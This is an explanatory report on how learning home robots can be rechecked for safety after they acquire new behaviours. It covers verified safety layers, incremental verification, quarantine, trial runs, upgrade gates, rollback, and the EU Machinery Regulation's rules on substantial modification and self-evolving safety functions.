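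This filter identifies the target from the policy's attention, the internal values that show which parts of the image most influence its output. This saves time but makes the filter depend on the network it is supposed to restrain. If further learning changed the policy's attention, the filter could treat a hazard as the target and let the arm touch it. Users would therefore have to retest such a filter after each update.

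*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds the barrier condition into how the model generates actions, so the model can account for a hazard over several future movements. On Hu and colleagues' benchmark, the robot avoided collisions in 82.81 per cent of episodes and completed 81.62 per cent of tasks. Both figures are higher than those for AEGIS, but the robot still collided in slightly more than one episode in six. The constraint is also no longer a separate component that an engineer can leave unchanged when replacing the model.

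### Whether a fixed layer can replace repeated checks

If the robot can act only through a verified layer, a single proof covers every behaviour it will ever learn, because the layer checks actions regardless of what produced them. An owner could teach the robot ten new behaviours in a day without waiting for ten assessments. This argument is sound for keeping a safe distance from people, as long as the layer's assumptions hold. A verified layer is also the most practical option for large networks, because nobody can yet prove much about them directly.

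The guarantee covers only the rules built into the layer. A control barrier function needs a quantity that changes gradually as the robot moves, such as distance. Some privacy rules can be expressed as limits on where the robot may go. For example, the survey by Manganaris and colleagues describes a robot that must never visit a conference room while the room is busy, which is much like the bathroom rule. But a robot waiting outside the bathroom can still film through the open door, and no limit on its movements would prevent that.

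A shield can enforce some rules that don't involve distance. "Never hand over a second dose within four hours" requires only a clock and a reliable record of doses. "Do not discuss the owner's medication with visitors" is harder to enforce, because the shield would have to detect what a sentence reveals and who can hear it. A rule that the robot may record someone only with their consent depends on whether that person understood the question. The shield could check whether someone pressed a button marked "I agree", but a person with dementia might press it without understanding.

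Language models can assess such rules, but slowly. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) contrasts fast geometric filters with systems that run about once a second, using language models to interpret the situation and translate instructions into formal logic. Once a second would be fast enough to decide whether to start a conversation about medicine, but too slow to avoid a collision, because a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels a metre between assessments. The language model can also be wrong, so its assessment is less certain than a proof.

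Blocking actions is not enough to enforce a duty to act. A shield can enforce a duty with a deadline by replacing the robot's current action with the required one while there is still time, for example by raising the alarm 50 seconds after a fall. To do this, the shield itself has to detect the fall and control the alarm. A simple speed filter does neither, so it would not detect a new behaviour that delays the alarm.

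The layer also relies on a model that a new behaviour can make inaccurate. If the owner teaches the robot to carry a full laundry basket, the robot may need longer to stop, and the basket may stick out beyond the robot's modelled shape. If the owner teaches it to help someone out of a chair, stopping halfway may make the person fall. The layer would still enforce its rule, but the proof would no longer apply to the real situation. Even an official limit can be unsuitable. Thumm and colleagues point out that the draft standard for industrial robots treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe, although a heavy robot can exceed the limits on contact force at that speed.

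Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, therefore argue that each new version of a skill needs its own check, even on a robot that already enforces rules at run time. Their checks include whether the existing rules still constrain the new version and whether the robot can still abort safely. In simulation, they put a robot through six rounds of upgrades, some of them deliberately faulty. When the robot installed every upgrade without checks, 60 per cent of activations were unsafe by the last round. With the checks, none were, but task success was 67.4 per cent, compared with 72.9 without them. The experiment counted unsafe versions that became active rather than injuries or damage, so it doesn't show how much harm a fixed layer would have prevented. But it supports the narrower claim that someone has to confirm the layer still fits each new skill, which can be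 a much smaller job than assessing the whole behaviour.

A policy that learns behind a shield may come to depend on it. In the Snake experiments, Könighofer and colleagues trained some players with a shield and others without. With a shield during play, all of them won between 906 and 925 of 1,000 games. Without it, the player trained without a shield won 870, while those trained with one won between 698 and 776. In most of the experiments, the players trained with a shield also caused more collisions when it was removed. These players had seldom or never experienced the consequences of a dangerous move, and penalising them for each blocked move only partly helped. A home robot trained this way should stop working whenever its safety layer fails, because it may then act less safely than a robot trained without one.

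### Keeping the layer separate from the learning

A fixed layer is useful only if nothing can change or bypass it, which depends on the design of the whole robot as well as on the model. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) drew up 149 criteria for judging whether large, general-purpose robot models are ready for industry, covering both the models' abilities and what they need around them. They used a language model to assess 324 robot models and compared its judgements with those of experts. Even the best robot models met only a fraction of the criteria. They conclude that progress depends more on building safety, among other things, into systems that can be audited than on isolated benchmark successes.

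In a home robot, every motor command would have to pass through the layer, including commands from programs written by the owner or a language model. The learning software should not be able to change the layer's code or its settings, such as the half-metre distance or the constant γ. It should not be able to change the layer's inputs either, so the layer needs its own person detector, or at least a fixed copy that changes only after a new assessment. Legal limits on learned changes to safety functions are another reason for this separation.

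With such a layer, the owner could start using the tap behaviour at once, as far as the bathroom rule is concerned. The robot would drive to the door, and the layer would stop it there if the detector found somebody inside. A layer that controls only movement could not stop the robot from reading out the owner's prescriptions when the doorbell rings, so that behaviour would still need a check before use.

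## How much downtime a check causes, and how to reduce it

How much work an owner loses to a check depends on how long the check takes and what the robot can do in the meantime. If a robot acquires k behaviours a day, each needs a check of T hours, and the robot stops completely every time, it is available for this share of the day:

availability = 1 − kT/24

Three checks of two hours each leave 75 per cent. The two hours are an assumption, and all the availability figures here are illustrative arithmetic. The checks in earlier examples take anything from less than a second to more than a day:

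| Check | Time | Availability with one check a day |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the preconditions of a newly taught behaviour | Under 1 second | Over 99.99% |
| Model checking seven properties of the Care-O-bot | 65 seconds | 99.9% |
| 300 test runs of 30 seconds on the robot | 2.5 hours | 90% |
| 3,000 test runs of 30 seconds on the robot | 25 hours | None |
| Proving one rule for a Turtlebot network, at the time limit | 36 hours | None |

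A robot that acquired one behaviour a day and stopped for 25 hours to check each one would never work again, because new behaviours would arrive faster than it could check them. None of these times come from records of work lost to new assessments in a home or factory. The effect of downtime also depends on when it happens, which the average doesn't show. Two hours at night may not affect the owner, but two hours in the evening could mean a missed medicine reminder.

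A robot can also be switched on and still do no work. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a safety layer on six simulated tasks for robot arms. On five of them, it removed 98 to 100 per cent of rule violations, but the robot completed no task while the layer was on. The researchers had placed a forbidden zone in the middle of the arm's work area. Near that zone, the layer replaced the whole movement command with zero, which happened on 75 to 100 per cent of steps. Violations fell because the arm hardly moved. Even without the layer, the robot succeeded at only one task, in 2 per cent of attempts, so the experiment is a poor measure of how much work the layer prevented. The researchers sensibly recommend confirming that a safety layer lets a known good movement through before testing it against unsafe ones.

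### Quarantine and night-time checks

Quarantine avoids most of the downtime. The robot keeps the new behaviour disabled until it has passed its check, and goes on using the approved ones. If the check runs on spare computing capacity, the robot loses no working time, but the owner must still wait at least T to use the new behaviour. The wait is longer if behaviours have to queue. Three behaviours taught together, each needing two hours on the same processor, become available after two, four and six hours.

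Waiting two hours for the tap behaviour is a small inconvenience, but some changes are urgent. Suppose a doctor stops a medicine at noon and the owner corrects the robot's one o'clock reminder. If the correction is quarantined for two hours and the old reminder stays active, the robot will tell the owner to take the medicine the doctor stopped.

When a new behaviour is due to replace a faulty one, someone has to decide what the robot does during the check. The robot should stop using the original tap behaviour as soon as anyone discovers that it sends the robot into occupied bathrooms, even if a bath overflows before the amended version passes. But it should keep using a fall alarm that misses one fall in three, because switching the alarm off would mean missing every fall. Disabling a behaviour rarely breaks a prohibition, but it can easily break a duty to act. The manufacturer should decide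 in advance which behaviours the robot may switch off while a replacement is being checked.

Quarantine also requires behaviours that can be separated from one another. If one large network controls everything, retraining it to fold towels may also change how it approaches people. The robot then has to keep using the old network until the entire new one has passed. Qin and colleagues raise this objection to their own method in *Governed Capability Evolution*, since a single network has no separate skills to compare or replace.

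If the robot has too little spare capacity during the day, it can run its checks while it charges. With eight hours of charging a night, it loses no working time as long as the total checking time, kT, is no more than eight hours, which allows four two-hour checks. But the owner may have to wait much longer to use a new behaviour. If charging starts at 11 p.m., a behaviour taught at 8 a.m. is not ready until 1 a.m. the next day. Five new behaviours a day would need ten hours of checks, two more than the night allows, so the backlog would grow by one behaviour a day.

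A 36-hour proof would take five nights, and the verifier would have to save its progress each morning. Test runs that require the robot to move can't take place in the charging dock. A robot that has to listen for falls at night also needs enough computing power to run the check while it listens.

### Reusing parts of an earlier proof

A shorter check helps under every arrangement. If the robot has changed only slightly since its last check, a verifier may be able to reuse some of the earlier work.

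In the toy network from the discussion of proofs, the robot's speed was the sum of two neurons' outputs, a − b and b − a, with negative values replaced by zero. The verifier proved a speed limit by splitting the problem into two cases, a ≥ b and b > a. Suppose further training changes a − b to a − 1.05b. The old bounds no longer apply, but the verifier can go straight to the same two cases, recalculate the bound in each, and prove again that the speed never exceeds 1.

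*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) presents IVAN, a verifier that works this way. It keeps a compact record of the splits that mattered in the earlier proof and uses them to guide the proof for the updated network. On a range of difficult networks, it was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting again, and at best 43 times as fast. On a standard set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, it averaged 3.8 times the speed of starting again. Reuse is harder for networks than for ordinary programs, where an update often affects only a small part of the code.

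An average speed-up of 2.4 would shorten a two-hour check to 50 minutes. If the robot stopped for three such checks a day, its availability would rise from 75 to about 90 per cent. A 36-hour proof would still take 15 hours. The best-case speed-up would reduce it to 50 minutes, but a manufacturer can't plan on that. The first proof would be no faster, and an old split is likely to become less useful as the network changes.

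*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes another way to reuse work, across several questions about the same network. The verifier records combinations of neuron states it has found to be impossible, such as both neurons in the toy network being above zero, and skips them when it checks the next question. This made the verifier Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast. The record stays valid if the next question covers a narrower range of readings, but it may be wrong after retraining. For example, if the second neuron's output became b − a + 0.1, both neurons could be above zero at once, and a verifier that skipped this case might approve an unsafe network. The method therefore suits a long list of related checks on one version of a policy, whereas IVAN's method suits checking a new version.

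For if-then behaviours, an engineer can often see which properties a change affects and recheck only those. This requires good records of what each earlier proof assumed. If a proof assumed that the bathroom has one door, for example, nobody should reuse it after a builder adds another. Fisher and colleagues list this among the challenges for engineers, who have to track each assumption and its source, and update the verification when the system or its requirements change.

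### Solving a model before the robot needs the answer

Sometimes a behaviour stays the same, but the conditions under which it passed change. The camera lens may be dirty, or the residents may be taking longer baths. With parametric model checking, a program solves the robot's model once, using variables for the quantities that might change, and produces a formula. To recheck the behaviour, the robot only has to put the current values into the formula.

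Suppose the robot stands outside an occupied bathroom and looks in once a minute. With probability m, it misses the person and enters. Otherwise it waits for a minute, during which the person leaves with probability d. If the person stays, the robot looks again and everything is as it was at the start. The probability V that the robot will intrude on this person therefore satisfies

V = m + (1 − m)(1 − d)V, which gives V = m / (m + d − md)

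If the robot misses the person on 1 per cent of looks and the person leaves in 10 per cent of minutes, V is about 9 per cent. V is much higher than the miss rate because the robot may look many times before the person leaves. If a dirty lens doubles the miss rate to 2 per cent, V rises to 17 per cent. Looking less often reduces V. If the robot looks only every ten minutes, the person has a 65 per cent chance of leaving between looks, and V falls to about 1.5 per cent at the original miss rate. These figures assume that one miss does not make the next more likely, but a robot that misses a person behind a shower curtain will probably miss them again on the next look.

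A real model has far more states than this one. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) reports that tools can derive such formulas for models with thousands of states. It proposes deriving them before a mission, because repeating the whole calculation on a working robot could take too much time and power.

The robot may have only a range for its miss rate. The formula then gives a range for V, which rises with m and falls with d. If m lies between 0.5 and 2 per cent and d between 5 and 15 per cent, V is 29 per cent in the worst case, with the highest m and the lowest d, and 3 per cent in the best. With a limit of 5 per cent, the robot would have to stop using the behaviour until it had better estimates.

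The formula covers new values, but if the owner teaches the robot a new behaviour, such as knocking, the model gains new states and someone has to derive another formula. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2019) therefore considers the method better suited to systems whose structure is fixed or has only a few possible configurations. For systems whose structure changes often, it suggests statistical model checking, which estimates the probability of a violation from many simulated runs. This avoids rebuilding the model after each change, but the precision of the estimate depends on the number of runs.

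### Deciding in advance what the robot can learn

Fisher and colleagues suggest limiting what the robot can learn to protect important properties. Such limits let the manufacturer do most of the checking before it sells the robot.

For taught behaviours, the limit could be a template. Any behaviour that sends the robot to the bathroom would automatically include the precondition "the bathroom is empty", which the owner could not remove. The owner could still choose how long the tap must run and whether the robot turns it off or only reports it. Ten yes-or-no choices of this kind would give 1,024 possible versions. Checking them one by one, at 65 seconds each, would take over 18 hours, which is easily manageable for a manufacturer that does it once. The manufacturer may not even need to check each version separately. *Formal Modelling and Analysis of a Self-Adaptive Robotic System* (2023)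 describes family-based model checking, which examines several versions of a model in a single run and works with established model checkers such as NuSMV. When the owner makes a choice, the robot only has to look up whether that version passed.

For a neural network, the manufacturer could freeze the weights and let learning adjust only a few settings, like the force limit in GentleHumanoid, within a range it has already checked. A regulator might also agree to that range in advance.

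The drawback is that the robot can't learn harmless behaviours that the manufacturer did not think of. To avoid this, it could adopt behaviours from the approved range immediately and quarantine any others for a full check. The more of the owner's requests the range covers, the less often anyone has to wait.

### Checking on another machine

The manufacturer could also check an exact copy of the new behaviour on its own computers. This leaves the robot's processor free and lets several machines share the work. If each rule takes 36 hours to check, ten computers could check ten rules in a day and a half instead of the 15 days one computer would need, although each proof may still take just as long.

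The result applies only to the version the manufacturer received, so it is no longer valid if the owner edits the behaviour or the robot keeps learning in the meantime. The remote model also has to match the robot's body and the house.

Some checks require information about the household that the owner may not want to share. For example, enforcing a privacy rule should not require anyone to upload pictures of people bathing. A model that assumes people can enter or leave the home at any time avoids this problem because it needs no record of the residents' habits. If the internet connection fails, the robot should keep the learned behaviour in quarantine.

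### Trial running without control

During a trial run, also called shadow deployment, the new version receives the same sensor data as the approved one and calculates what it would do, but only the approved version controls the robot. For example, when somebody runs a bath, the new version of the tap behaviour might calculate that it would enter the bathroom at 7:10. The robot records this and compares it with its record of who was in the bathroom at that time, so it can detect the violation without entering.

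In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin and colleagues put a trial run between isolated tests and adoption. The isolated tests found 60 per cent of the problems detected before adoption, and the trial runs found the other 40 per cent. Only the trial runs revealed versions that retried too often under realistic timing. Without the trial runs, the share of adopted versions that led to unsafe behaviour would have risen from zero to about 6 per cent, according to a recalculation based mostly on existing logs. The whole study was simulated, including the "live" sensor data.

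The checks before adoption took negligible computing time, about 7 milliseconds per version in a simple simulation and 2 to 5 seconds in one with realistic physics. Most of that time went to running the tests rather than deciding whether to accept the version. In a real home, the robot also has to wait for the relevant situation to arise. If someone runs a bath twice a week, observing 20 baths takes ten weeks. Even if the new version would have behaved correctly in all 20, its true violation rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, by the same calculation that gives the 3/n bound for larger samples.

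A trial run also can't show what would happen after the new version first decides differently from the approved one. If the new version would have entered the bathroom but the approved version stayed in the hall, the next camera image still comes from the hall. The trial can therefore test the decision to enter, but not whether the robot would leave within ten seconds if somebody walked in. Running two large networks at once may also require more computing power than the robot has.

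### What the admission checks caught

Both 2026 studies treat a robot's skills as replaceable modules with version numbers. A newly trained version must pass an admission check, or gate, before it replaces the old one, and the robot keeps the old version in case it needs to revert. Neither study used a real robot.

*Governed Capability Evolution* applies four checks to each new version of a skill: whether the rest of the robot's software can still use it, whether existing rules still constrain it, whether it behaves much as expected, and whether the robot can still recover if it fails. Qin and colleagues illustrate the recovery check with a new grasping skill that grips 40 per cent harder and omits a check on the gripper's alignment. Each movement stays within the force limit, so a layer that checks single actions would allow it. But the robot's recovery procedure relies on the alignment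 check, so the robot might no longer be able to undo a failed grasp.

In a screening test, the checks blocked 18 of 24 faulty upgrades and none of the 18 good ones. The six that got through were borderline cases, which the researchers say later stages caught. Another test in the same paper casts doubt on the result for good upgrades. It used three sets of limits, the strictest for robots that share a space with people. The checks caught every faulty upgrade under all three, but had an error rate of 54 to 64 per cent. The paper labels this the rate of false acceptance, which can't be right if no faulty upgrade got through. The text also attributes the higher rate under stricter limits to more refusals, including of good upgrades. Most likely, the checks caught every faulty upgrade only by refusing more than half of the good ones.

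The upgrades that passed also brought little benefit. In the experiment with six rounds of upgrades, robots with the checks ended with a task success rate about two percentage points higher than that of robots that never changed, which was 65.5 per cent. Although the robots with the checks adopted no unsafe version, they still broke or nearly broke a rule in 9.4 per cent of runs.

*Evolving Skill Modules* used a single gate based on test results. In simulation, two robot arms had to bring a peg and a plate together and insert the peg. Qin and colleagues carried out four training runs of 13 rounds, with a new version produced in each round. In three rounds of each run, they deliberately damaged the new version by adding random noise to its weights. The gate tested the old and new versions on 30 fresh attempts each, and accepted the new one if its average reward was no more than 10 per cent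 below the old one's.

The gate refused all 12 damaged versions. The researchers acknowledge that this was almost inevitable, because they had chosen the noise to cause a loss well above 10 per cent. The actual losses were between 16 and 36 per cent. The gate also refused 22.5 per cent of the undamaged versions, or about nine out of 40. Some of these may have been worse than the versions they would have replaced, since ordinary training can also make a policy worse.

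### Why a small test refuses good upgrades

Qin and colleagues attribute these refusals to the uncertainty of an average over so few attempts. Suppose the old and new versions are equally good, but the reward varies from one attempt to the next with a standard deviation of half its average. The difference between two averages of n attempts then has a standard deviation of

50% × √(2/n)

For 30 attempts this is about 13 per cent, so a difference of more than 10 per cent can easily arise by chance. The new version will look at least that much worse about 22 per cent of the time. More attempts reduce these refusals, but they also make the check longer. If each attempt takes 30 seconds on one robot, the figures are:

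| Attempts per version | Equally good versions refused | Time to test both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22% | 30 minutes |
| 120 | 6% | 2 hours |
| 270 | 1% | 4.5 hours |

The assumed variation is illustrative, and the match with the study's 22.5 per cent does not show that chance was the only cause. The researchers did not vary the number of attempts. The refusal rates in the four runs were also 0, 0, 40 and 50 per cent, which would be unusual if random error affected all the runs equally. In the two runs with refusals, rewards may have varied more, or training may have produced more versions that were actually worse.

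A small sample can also let bad versions through. Under the same assumptions, a version that is 15 per cent worse would pass a 30-attempt test about 35 per cent of the time. Raising the permitted loss from 10 to 20 per cent would mean refusing only 6 per cent of equally good versions, with no extra attempts, but would let even more bad ones through. A better way to save time is to use existing records. If they gave the old version's average precisely, only the new version's average would be uncertain. Thirty new attempts would then reduce refusals to about 14 per cent in half the testing time, provided that conditions had not changed since those records were made.

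Comparing each version only with the one before it also lets small losses accumulate. Ten accepted upgrades that each lose 9 per cent would leave the robot with 39 per cent of its original reward. A gate should therefore also compare new versions with a fixed standard, which for a regulatory rule should be the rule itself.

### Returning to the old version

Rollback means replacing a faulty version with the previous approved one. It can keep the robot from standing idle while someone repairs the new version, but only after the problem has appeared in operation.

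In *Evolving Skill Modules*, Qin and colleagues also tried adopting every version without a gate and rolling back if the average reward fell more than 15 per cent below its recent level. Rollback caught nine of the 12 damaged versions and never triggered on an undamaged one. All three misses occurred in the same run, where the measured losses were between 6 and 13.4 per cent, below the trigger. In a further test with milder noise, rollback never triggered when the loss was below 15 per cent. An owner who relies on rollback alone therefore has to accept any loss smaller than the trigger.

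Rolling back to the old version doesn't always work. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, researchers upgraded the simulated robot, then disturbed it with sensor noise, delays or moved objects. Rollback restored a safe, working state in about 80 per cent of attempts. *Governed Capability Evolution* estimates that the figure would have been 58 per cent without a check, before the upgrade was adopted, that recovery was possible. The old version may also no longer suit its surroundings. If the owner has replaced a swinging bathroom door with a sliding one, the old version may not be able to open it.

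A robot should roll back to its old version before the new one violates a regulatory rule. For example, suppose the robot must leave an occupied bathroom within ten seconds. If the old version took five seconds and the new one starts taking eight, the robot can already return to the old version.

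## When the law requires a changed robot to be assessed again

A program can compare a newly taught behaviour with the robot's others in under a second. A legal assessment takes much more work, because it requires a risk assessment, technical documentation and, for some products, an examination by an outside body. Whether a learned change requires one depends more on who made the change, whether it makes the robot more dangerous, and whether the manufacturer planned it than on how much the robot has changed.

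The main law in Europe is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* moved the date from 14 January, which is the date given in the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products* (2023).

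Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must carry out a conformity assessment, the legal procedure for showing that a product meets the requirements. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. The manufacturer can do the assessment itself for most kinds of machine, but for some riskier kinds it must involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to examine products.

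### Machine or household appliance?

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) does not apply to household appliances for domestic use if they fall under EU laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. It does not define "household appliance". Its preamble gives washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example of an excluded product and does not mention robots.

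A robot vacuum cleaner is most naturally classed as an appliance. A home assistant with an arm is harder to classify, because it does housework but also moves among people and hands them things. The Machinery Regulation can still cover a robot used at home, since it has special provisions for machines that consumers use. The Commission's guide to the 2006 directive described household appliances as equipment for housekeeping, such as washing, cleaning and cooking. The EU also listed ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, among the standards for meeting that directive. Both suggest that a robot that fetches, carries and physically supports people is machinery. The manufacturer of a robot that only tidies could reasonably argue that it is an appliance, and the text does not settle the matter.

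The classification greatly affects how much outside scrutiny a robot receives. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) note that manufacturers of radio equipment can assess its safety themselves, even without following an official standard. An excluded robot would also be exempt from all the Machinery Regulation's requirements for machines that learn.

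### What counts as a substantial modification

A substantial modification is a change that makes a new conformity assessment necessary. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change has to meet all of these conditions:

- It happens after the machine has gone on sale or into use, by physical or digital means.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
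- It makes further protection necessary. This means either guards or protective devices that require a change to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Learned changes are digital, so they can qualify, but the other conditions exclude many of them. The following examples are invented, and the manufacturer planned only the second:

| Change | Substantial modification? | Reason |
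|---|---|---|
| An owner teaches the robot the tap behaviour | Probably not | Intruding on a bather does not normally cause injury |
| An update lets the robot carry laundry, as the manufacturer planned and assessed before sale | No | The manufacturer planned it |
| A care company teaches the robot to help people out of chairs, which requires a new force sensor linked to the safety controls | Yes | It creates a new hazard and requires a new protective device |
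| A care company fits a longer arm, and the robot needs a wider base to stay upright | Yes | It requires a measure to keep the robot stable |
| Further training makes the robot pass closer to people, and retraining would correct this | Probably not | It requires no new protective device |

The tap behaviour was the reason for checking the robot, but it might not require a new assessment under the Regulation, which defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. A robot that enters while someone is in the bath breaks the invented bathroom rule, but it creates a hazard only if, for example, the startled bather might slip. A privacy rule would therefore need its own provision on when to reassess a robot.

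The last row of the table shows a different weakness in the definition. A learned change can make the robot more dangerous without requiring any new guard, sensor or support, because the remedy is to change the software back. On a literal reading, such a change is not substantial, even if the danger is serious. The definition is better suited to factory machines, where a new danger usually calls for a new fence or switch, than to robots whose dangers can come from their training.

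### Who has to carry out the assessment

Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's legal obligations for it. They must assess the parts the change affects, declare on their own responsibility that the machine complies, and keep the documents. The care company that taught the robot to help people out of chairs would have to do this. The threshold is lower for an importer or distributor, which is treated as the manufacturer if it changes a product in a way that might affect compliance.

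Owners who are not professional users are exempt if they change their own machine for their own use. The man who taught his robot the tap behaviour would not have to arrange a new assessment even if the change were substantial. The exemption is reasonable, since few owners could write a risk assessment, but it means the law relies on the manufacturer to prevent dangerous teaching. It also leaves visitors less well protected, because a behaviour is just as dangerous to a guest whether the owner or a technician taught it.

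These provisions are hard to apply to a robot that learns from its own experience. The obligations fall on a "natural or legal person" (a human being or an organisation), but neither has made the particular change. The manufacturer planned for the robot to learn, so it can argue that whatever the robot learns was foreseen and is never a substantial modification.

A manufacturer that calls a change foreseen should be able to show where it assessed the resulting hazards, because its original risk assessment has to include hazards that were foreseeable, when the machine went on sale, as part of an intended evolution of its behaviour. According to the preamble, the assessment should also cover planned software updates. A statement that "the robot can learn new tasks" shows that the manufacturer expected new behaviours, but not that it assessed the danger of lifting a person. The Regulation does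 not specify how detailed the plan has to be, so manufacturers and authorities may well disagree.

When a new assessment is necessary, it has to come before the modified robot goes into service. Quarantine avoids downtime if the change is only in software, but a robot with a new arm may have to stand idle unless the company puts the old arm back.

### Learning that affects a safety function

The strictest rules concern learning in the parts of a machine that protect people. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. Annex I, Part A lists six categories of product that a notified body must examine. Two of them involve "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", one for safety components sold separately and the other for systems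 built into a machine.

The tap behaviour is not a safety function, because it is meant to save water. A detector that stops the robot before it hits someone does perform a safety function, and a notified body has to examine it if it keeps learning in the home. If a network only chooses where the robot goes and a separate fixed layer prevents collisions, the network performs no safety function and does not need this examination, which gives the fixed layer a legal advantage as well as a technical one.

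The manufacturer can choose from three procedures. In type-examination, the notified body examines the design, and the manufacturer makes sure every unit matches it. In full quality assurance, the notified body approves and supervises the manufacturer's system for designing, making and testing the product. In unit verification, the notified body examines each machine individually, which would be impractical for thousands of home robots that each learn something different.

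The examination covers only the learning system, not the whole robot, as the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026) confirm. These sheets, which give notified bodies general guidance, also put the maximum validity of a type-examination certificate at five years, so a manufacturer that relies on one has to return to the notified body even if nothing has changed.

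Certificates issued under the 2006 directive remain valid until they expire, but they do not cover the new requirements. According to the European Commission's draft minutes of an April meeting, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), a manufacturer can obtain a supplementary certificate that covers only AI safety, protection against cyberattacks, or both, so the new work is limited to the new requirements.

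### Whether a frozen network is "self-evolving"

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after deployment or also those that stopped learning before it. The company says that the term covers far more than many technologists would assume, and that the vast majority of deployed AI systems stopped learning before deployment. Whether these systems count as self-evolving therefore affects far more products than the rules for robots that learn at home.

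The preamble somewhat supports the narrower reading. It says the rules on third-party assessment should not apply to "software incapable of learning or evolving", and a frozen network can no longer learn. The safety requirements also refer to behaviour that evolves during the product's life and to a learning phase in which the machine may generate its own settings.

But the preamble's exclusion also requires the software to be programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, and nobody programmed a trained network's responses in the ordinary sense. According to the preamble, self-evolving systems need stricter treatment because they depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and may be connected to other systems. A frozen person detector also depends on its training data and is just as hard to inspect as one that is still learning.

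The narrower reading fits the word "evolving" better, but the reasons for the rule support the broader one. If a manufacturer retrains its detector every three months and sends the new version to every robot, the case falls somewhere between the two, because no robot learns by itself but the detector in each home still changes.

The Commission has not yet settled the dispute. It is preparing a guide to the Regulation with the help of an expert group. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a progress report from a company that sells compliance software, says that by 11 November 2026 the group had approved four chapters, but the editors had not yet agreed on the one about AI in safety functions. One approved chapter covers parts of the requirements for control systems, namely resistance to outside interference and the logging of software versions,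 but not the part about learning. Even the finished guide will not be binding, as the Commission confirmed at the April meeting, so a court could still read the term differently.

A manufacturer that freezes a detector may still need a notified body. Devices that detect people are also listed in Part B of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I, and manufacturers can assess Part B products themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. These are European standards written at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

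The robot standards ISO 10218, for industrial robots, and ISO 13482 matter mainly because they can help a manufacturer show that a robot complies, but whether a learned change is substantial depends on the Regulation. A manufacturer also cannot assume that a standard listed under the old directive covers learning. By April 2026, reviewers had nearly finished comparing about 670 existing standards with the new Regulation, and the European Commission planned to restrict the listing of some where they do not meet new requirements, including those on AI. People at the meeting were concerned that existing standards only partly covered these requirements.

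### What a robot may not learn

Some learned changes cannot be approved through reassessment, because the manufacturer must design the robot to prevent them. Section 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation's Annex III requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during a learning phase.

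If the risk assessment relies on a filter that keeps the robot at least 0.5 metres from people, the robot must not be able to lower that minimum to finish its work faster. It may be free to choose 0.7 metres, as long as the extra distance does not create another danger, such as blocking a staircase.

Section 1.2.1 adds three requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour that can work with varying levels of autonomy:

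- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- The machine must be able to record data about safety-related decisions made by its software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for one year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

All machines also need a five-year log of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale. With these records, an authority investigating a collision could see which version of the detector was running and what it decided. The records would not show whether the network would make the same mistake elsewhere, so someone would still have to test it.

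The phrase "defined task" is difficult to apply to a robot that its owner can teach. If the manufacturer defines the task as "help around the house", the risk assessment has to cover almost anything the owner might think of. If the manufacturer lists 50 tasks, it can assess them all, but the owner cannot teach the tap behaviour unless it is on the list. Templates are a workable compromise. The manufacturer could define "go to a room when a household sensor gives a signal" as a task and assess the hazards of moving between rooms, while the owner chooses the sensor and the room.

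### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act would have given many manufacturers of learning machines a second set of requirements. It applies to AI used as a safety component in products under other EU laws, if those products need a third-party assessment or an equivalent check. An annex lists these laws in two sections. High-risk AI in products under Section A has to meet the AI Act's detailed requirements. The European Commission explains in its draft guidelines that only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products under Section B.

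The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, moved machinery from Section A to Section B in 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) says that AI in machinery will have to comply only with its sector's safety rules, with an equivalent level of protection. The Commission is to add AI requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028 through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Until those requirements apply, the main rules on learning machines will be those already in the Machinery Regulation, including section 1.2.1.

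This avoids two overlapping assessments of the same detector, but it leaves manufacturers without the final AI requirements for a robot they may be designing now. A robot sold in 2027 could still be learning after those requirements arrive. Some existing guidance is already out of date. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery says its members may check learning safety systems against the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI, but it approved that advice before the Omnibus moved machinery out of Section A.

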